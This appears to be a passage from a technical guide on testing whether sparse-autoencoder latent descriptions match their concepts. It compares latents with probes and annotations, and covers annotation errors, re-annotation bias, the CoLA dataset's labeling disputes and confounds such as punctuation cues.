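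If the misses have no visible pattern, the tester can train a second probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. A low score means the SAE has lost the information, while a high score means the information is spread over other latents. Smith and colleagues ran this test in their study of harmful prompts. Using the reconstruction lowered the probe's score by only 0.002 on ordinary test prompts, but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training data, while about 20 latents together could. So the SAE kept nearly all the information needed for familiar prompts, but spread it over several latents.

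That still leaves open whether the model or the SAE is responsible. Smith and colleagues suspect several causes contributed. One is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the SAE is working as intended.

Suppose two of the eight positive tokens that neither detector catches are abbreviations and the other six are annotation mistakes, such as "cold" in "cold weather". Suppose also that the five negative tokens that both detectors flag are diseases the annotator overlooked. An annotation that both detectors contradict is worth checking, but the detectors don't provide two independent pieces of evidence, because they use the same activations.

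Missing annotations are common when nobody tried to list every case. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, users tag their own posts, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) suggests that they leave out secondary topics more often than they add irrelevant ones. A post about applying for a PhD might mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag, so a latent for Europe that fired on it would count as wrong. Such apparent errors can be useful. *InterPLM* (2024), a study of SAEs for protein language models, uses latents to fill in missing annotations in protein databases.

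If 10 of the 15 negative tokens on which only the latent fires are symptoms, such as "fever", the description may be too narrow. In other cases, such firings show that the description names the wrong concept. Smith and colleagues made difficult negative examples by putting harmful text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count its words. If a latent described as "harmful requests" fired on these examples, it would probably be detecting dangerous subject matter, regardless of what the user asked for.

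The 10 negative tokens that only the probe flags are mostly drug names, and they are not evidence against the latent. The probe has partly learned to detect medical vocabulary, and training it on more drug names as negative examples should help.

Two positive tokens that only the latent catches are too few to interpret, but a larger group would be a reason to doubt the probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains how a probe can work on familiar combinations of concepts and fail on new ones. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations and concept B adds (−0.6, 0.8). A probe trained without examples of both together may learn that A is present when the first number is above 0.5. When both are present, the activations are (0.4, 0.8), so the probe misses A. Adding such examples to the training data would fix this probe, since a cut-off of 0.2 separates all the cases with A from those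 without it. SAEs can also fail on new combinations, so the latent isn't necessarily right when it contradicts the probe.

### How the corrections change the scores

Correcting the 11 annotations leaves 99 positive tokens, and the latent fires on 77 of them. Its F1 rises from 0.75 to 0.81, and the probe's rises from 0.88 to 0.93. The annotation errors had lowered both scores but hardly affected the gap between them.

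Narrowing the description removes the 16 abbreviations from the positive tokens. The latent then fires on 77 of the remaining 83, with 15 false firings, and its F1 is 0.88. For a fair comparison, the tester would need to retrain the probe on the narrower concept too.

It's harder to decide whether to broaden the description to include symptoms. The latent fires on 10 of them, but nobody has annotated the symptoms, so the tester doesn't know how many it misses. If the text contains 12 symptoms, the broader description has an F1 of 0.93. If it contains 30, the F1 is 0.85, which is lower than the F1 of the original description. A pattern in the false firings is therefore a reason to annotate the wider category, but the tester should wait for the result before changing the description.

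The tester wrote the new descriptions after seeing these tokens, so the improved scores are too high. A revised description needs a new test set, just as a latent chosen by a search does.

### Re-annotating without favouring the detectors

People tend to recheck the examples on which the detectors and the annotation disagree. Medical researchers have a version of this called discrepancy analysis, in which they compare a new test with an imperfect standard test, then give a third test only to the patients for whom the first two differ. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

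The same bias affects the disease example. Suppose 1% of the 870 tokens that neither detector flagged are really disease names. That adds about nine misses and lowers the latent's F1 from 0.81 to 0.77. A tester who rechecked only the disagreements would correct all the errors that had counted against the detectors but find none of these misses.

The solution is to re-annotate a random sample from every group, including those where all three agree, and to weight each sample by the size of its group. The sample from the largest group needs to be fairly big. If the tester checked 100 of its 870 tokens and found one mistake, the whole group could contain anywhere from one to about 47 mistakes.

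A third opinion also has errors. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compares a new test for respiratory infections with an established one. The two tests gave 86 conflicting results, and a third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases and with the established one in 31. The researchers did not change any results on this basis, because they had used the third test only on samples with conflicting results and it might also be wrong.

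Re-annotators should not see the detectors' outputs. In *The record is part of the task* (2026), maintenance engineers reviewed 168 records that a text classifier had apparently got wrong and sorted them into model errors, records whose label did not match the written account, and faults for which no label existed. These categories are also useful for checking a latent. But the engineers saw the label and the model's prediction while they judged, and the paper acknowledges that this may have biased them towards the model's prediction. They also did not review any records that the classifier had apparently got right.

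Deleting the disputed examples doesn't solve the problem either. JCoLA is a collection of Japanese sentences that linguists have judged acceptable or unacceptable. *JCoLA* (2023) reports that a majority of native speakers agreed with the linguists on 79.5% of 200 sentences from the main part. In a second part, agreement was 100% on 1,371 sentences, but only because the researchers had removed the 380 on which the majority disagreed with the linguists. With those included, it would have been 78%. Removing them may make the test data cleaner, but the remaining sentences are easier.

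### The errors in CoLA

The best-known case of a latent contradicting its annotations involves CoLA, the English dataset that JCoLA was modeled on. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) collected 10,657 example sentences from linguistics books and papers. Most of the labels are the judgments of the linguists who published the sentences.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that latent 369585, in an SAE with a million latents, predicted CoLA's labels with an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to fire on ungrammatical text. Many of its apparent false positives also looked ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as correct. Logistic regression later found the same kind of labeling error, including "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and both methods flagged "An example of these substances be tobacco".

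Kantamneni and colleagues checked CoLA's labels on 1,000 random sentences against the majority vote of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B), which they treated as the correct answer, and found 25% disagreement. Warstadt and colleagues checked 200 sentences against the majority vote of five native speakers, all linguistics PhD students, and found 13% disagreement.

Both figures include more than wrong labels. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of the sentences contain errors from scanning the original publications. They attribute the other disagreements to missing context and differences in dialect, so both sides may be right in many of these cases. If the students would also have contradicted CoLA on about 13% of the larger sample, the models' vote and the students' vote must differ on at least 12% of it. The models and the students therefore applied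 somewhat different standards.

The wording of the question probably contributed. CoLA by design excludes sentences that break only rules taught in school, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. An early version of the prompt for the language models covered punctuation as well as grammar, which is a stricter test than the linguists used.

The latent's results are also mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues list the five sentences labelled as grammatical on which it fired most strongly, and consider most of them clearly ungrammatical. But two of the five move the verb to the front, as in "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English. A third contains "what all I said", which is normal in some American dialects. The latent may therefore detect odd wording in general, which often occurs in ungrammatical sentences.

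They then tested the classifiers against the language models' vote. The latent, an ordinary probe and a probe on 128 latents all agreed with the vote about as often as CoLA's labels did. On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, the single latent agreed with the vote most often and the ordinary probe least often.

That last result is weak evidence. Each sentence has only two possible labels, so where the vote contradicts CoLA, a classifier agrees with the vote exactly when it also contradicts CoLA. Random guessing would match the vote on about half of these sentences. The ordinary probe had learned to reproduce CoLA's labels, so it was bound to do badly here if it had learned them well. Comparing how often the latent contradicts CoLA on the disputed sentences and on the others would be more informative. If the rate is higher on the disputed sentences, the latent has some ability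 to identify the errors, but if the rates are similar, it is just a less accurate predictor of the labels.

### A description that is too broad, and one that is wrong

The "living room" latent's AUC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and the latent activated more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation. The description "mentions of living rooms or parlors" should therefore be restricted to English.

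An AUC of 0.64 is better than guessing, but it isn't good evidence that the latent partly detects French, because another latent, described as relating to materials for scientific experiments, scored 0.65 on the same texts. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect either that this description is poor or that the French test set contains an accidental clue.

For the Italy latent, the annotation conflicts with the description, "names of researchers and scientific authors". GPT-4o may have been given mostly Italian surnames in lists of authors and failed to identify them as Italian.

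A tester could check whether "Italy" or "researchers" better describes the latent by running it on four lists: Italian researchers, other researchers, Italian places and other places. A latent for Italy should fire on both Italian lists, and a latent for researchers should fire on both lists of researchers. If the latent fired only on Italian researchers, both descriptions would be too broad. The original dataset can't settle this because it only contrasts Italy with other countries.

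### When all three agree for the wrong reason

A confound in the dataset usually makes the latent, probe and annotation agree, so a tester who reads only the disagreements won't find it. For example, the latent for headlines from the Obama years seems to fire on strings of numbers. The best latent for headlines from the Trump years was similar, with a description about dates and percentages and an AUC of 0.812. Presumably numbers were more common in headlines from some periods than others, at least in this dataset. A tester could check this by repeating the comparison using only headlines without numbers.

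Latent 105150 exposed a clearer fault in the dataset. It distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Its automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", was wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues then looked at the last token of each text and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

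The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.975 on this dataset, but it had picked up the same clue. When the researchers ran it on more than 2.5 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The probe may also have learned something about AI writing, since it did much better than the latent. To find out, a tester would have to give all the texts the same ending and retrain the probe.

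Smith and colleagues found a similar problem before they compared SAEs with probes. Their harmful prompts came from one dataset and their harmless prompts from another. One of the latents that best separated the two seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The datasets also differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before training their final probes, and they doubt they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone.

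Inspecting latents can therefore improve the probe that serves as the reference. A probe's high score on uncleaned data may also be an inflated standard, because the probe can use accidental clues in the data. If a latent scores lower because it ignores such clues, the gap is not a fault in the latent.

### Choosing a verdict

After these tests, the tester can decide what to do with the description.

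| Verdict | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | High precision and recall on new data, including difficult negatives, and clearly better than random SAEs | A disease latent whose few errors follow no pattern |
| Narrow | High precision, and a short rule that predicts the misses | "Living room", restricted to English |
| Broaden | False firings from a wider category, and high recall when someone annotates that category | Diseases and symptoms, if the latent catches most symptoms |
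| Assign to a group | Several latents that together cover the concept with few false firings | Upper-case and lower-case L |
| Reject | Firings that follow something other than the description | "Names of researchers" for the Italy latent |
| Leave undecided | Too few positives, disputed annotations or a confound that nobody can remove | The CoLA latent as a detector of grammatical errors |

A tester can reject the match between a latent and an annotation and still keep the latent's description. The best latent for fake news had an AUC of 0.968 and the description "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations". That description may well be correct. Changing it to "fake news" would be a mistake, because the latent would probably fire on a truthful article about a conspiracy theory.

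The tester should also record whether the fault lies in the description or in the SAE. A better description solves the problem with "living room". For the latent that misses "short", noting the exceptions would make the description more accurate, but the SAE would still lack a reliable latent for S. In *DECODE* (2026), experts assigned latents to five diagnostic categories and found SAE failures that an automatic method had accepted as valid.

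These decisions involve judgment, so it helps to write down the required precision and recall before looking at the results. *DECODE* covers 16,384 latents, but experts labelled only 233 by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. The paper states that its reference answers reflect the author's interpretation of the categories and are not an independent ground truth. For the 33 latents that two or three experts had labelled, taking a majority vote changed 21 labels, for a net gain of only nine correct ones.

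Suppose the tester of the disease latent had required a recall of at least 0.75. The latent detected 72 of the 100 annotated positives, so its true recall is probably between 0.62 and 0.80. That range includes 0.75, so the result is "undecided". With 2,000 positives and the same measured recall, the range would be 0.70 to 0.74, and the original description would fail.
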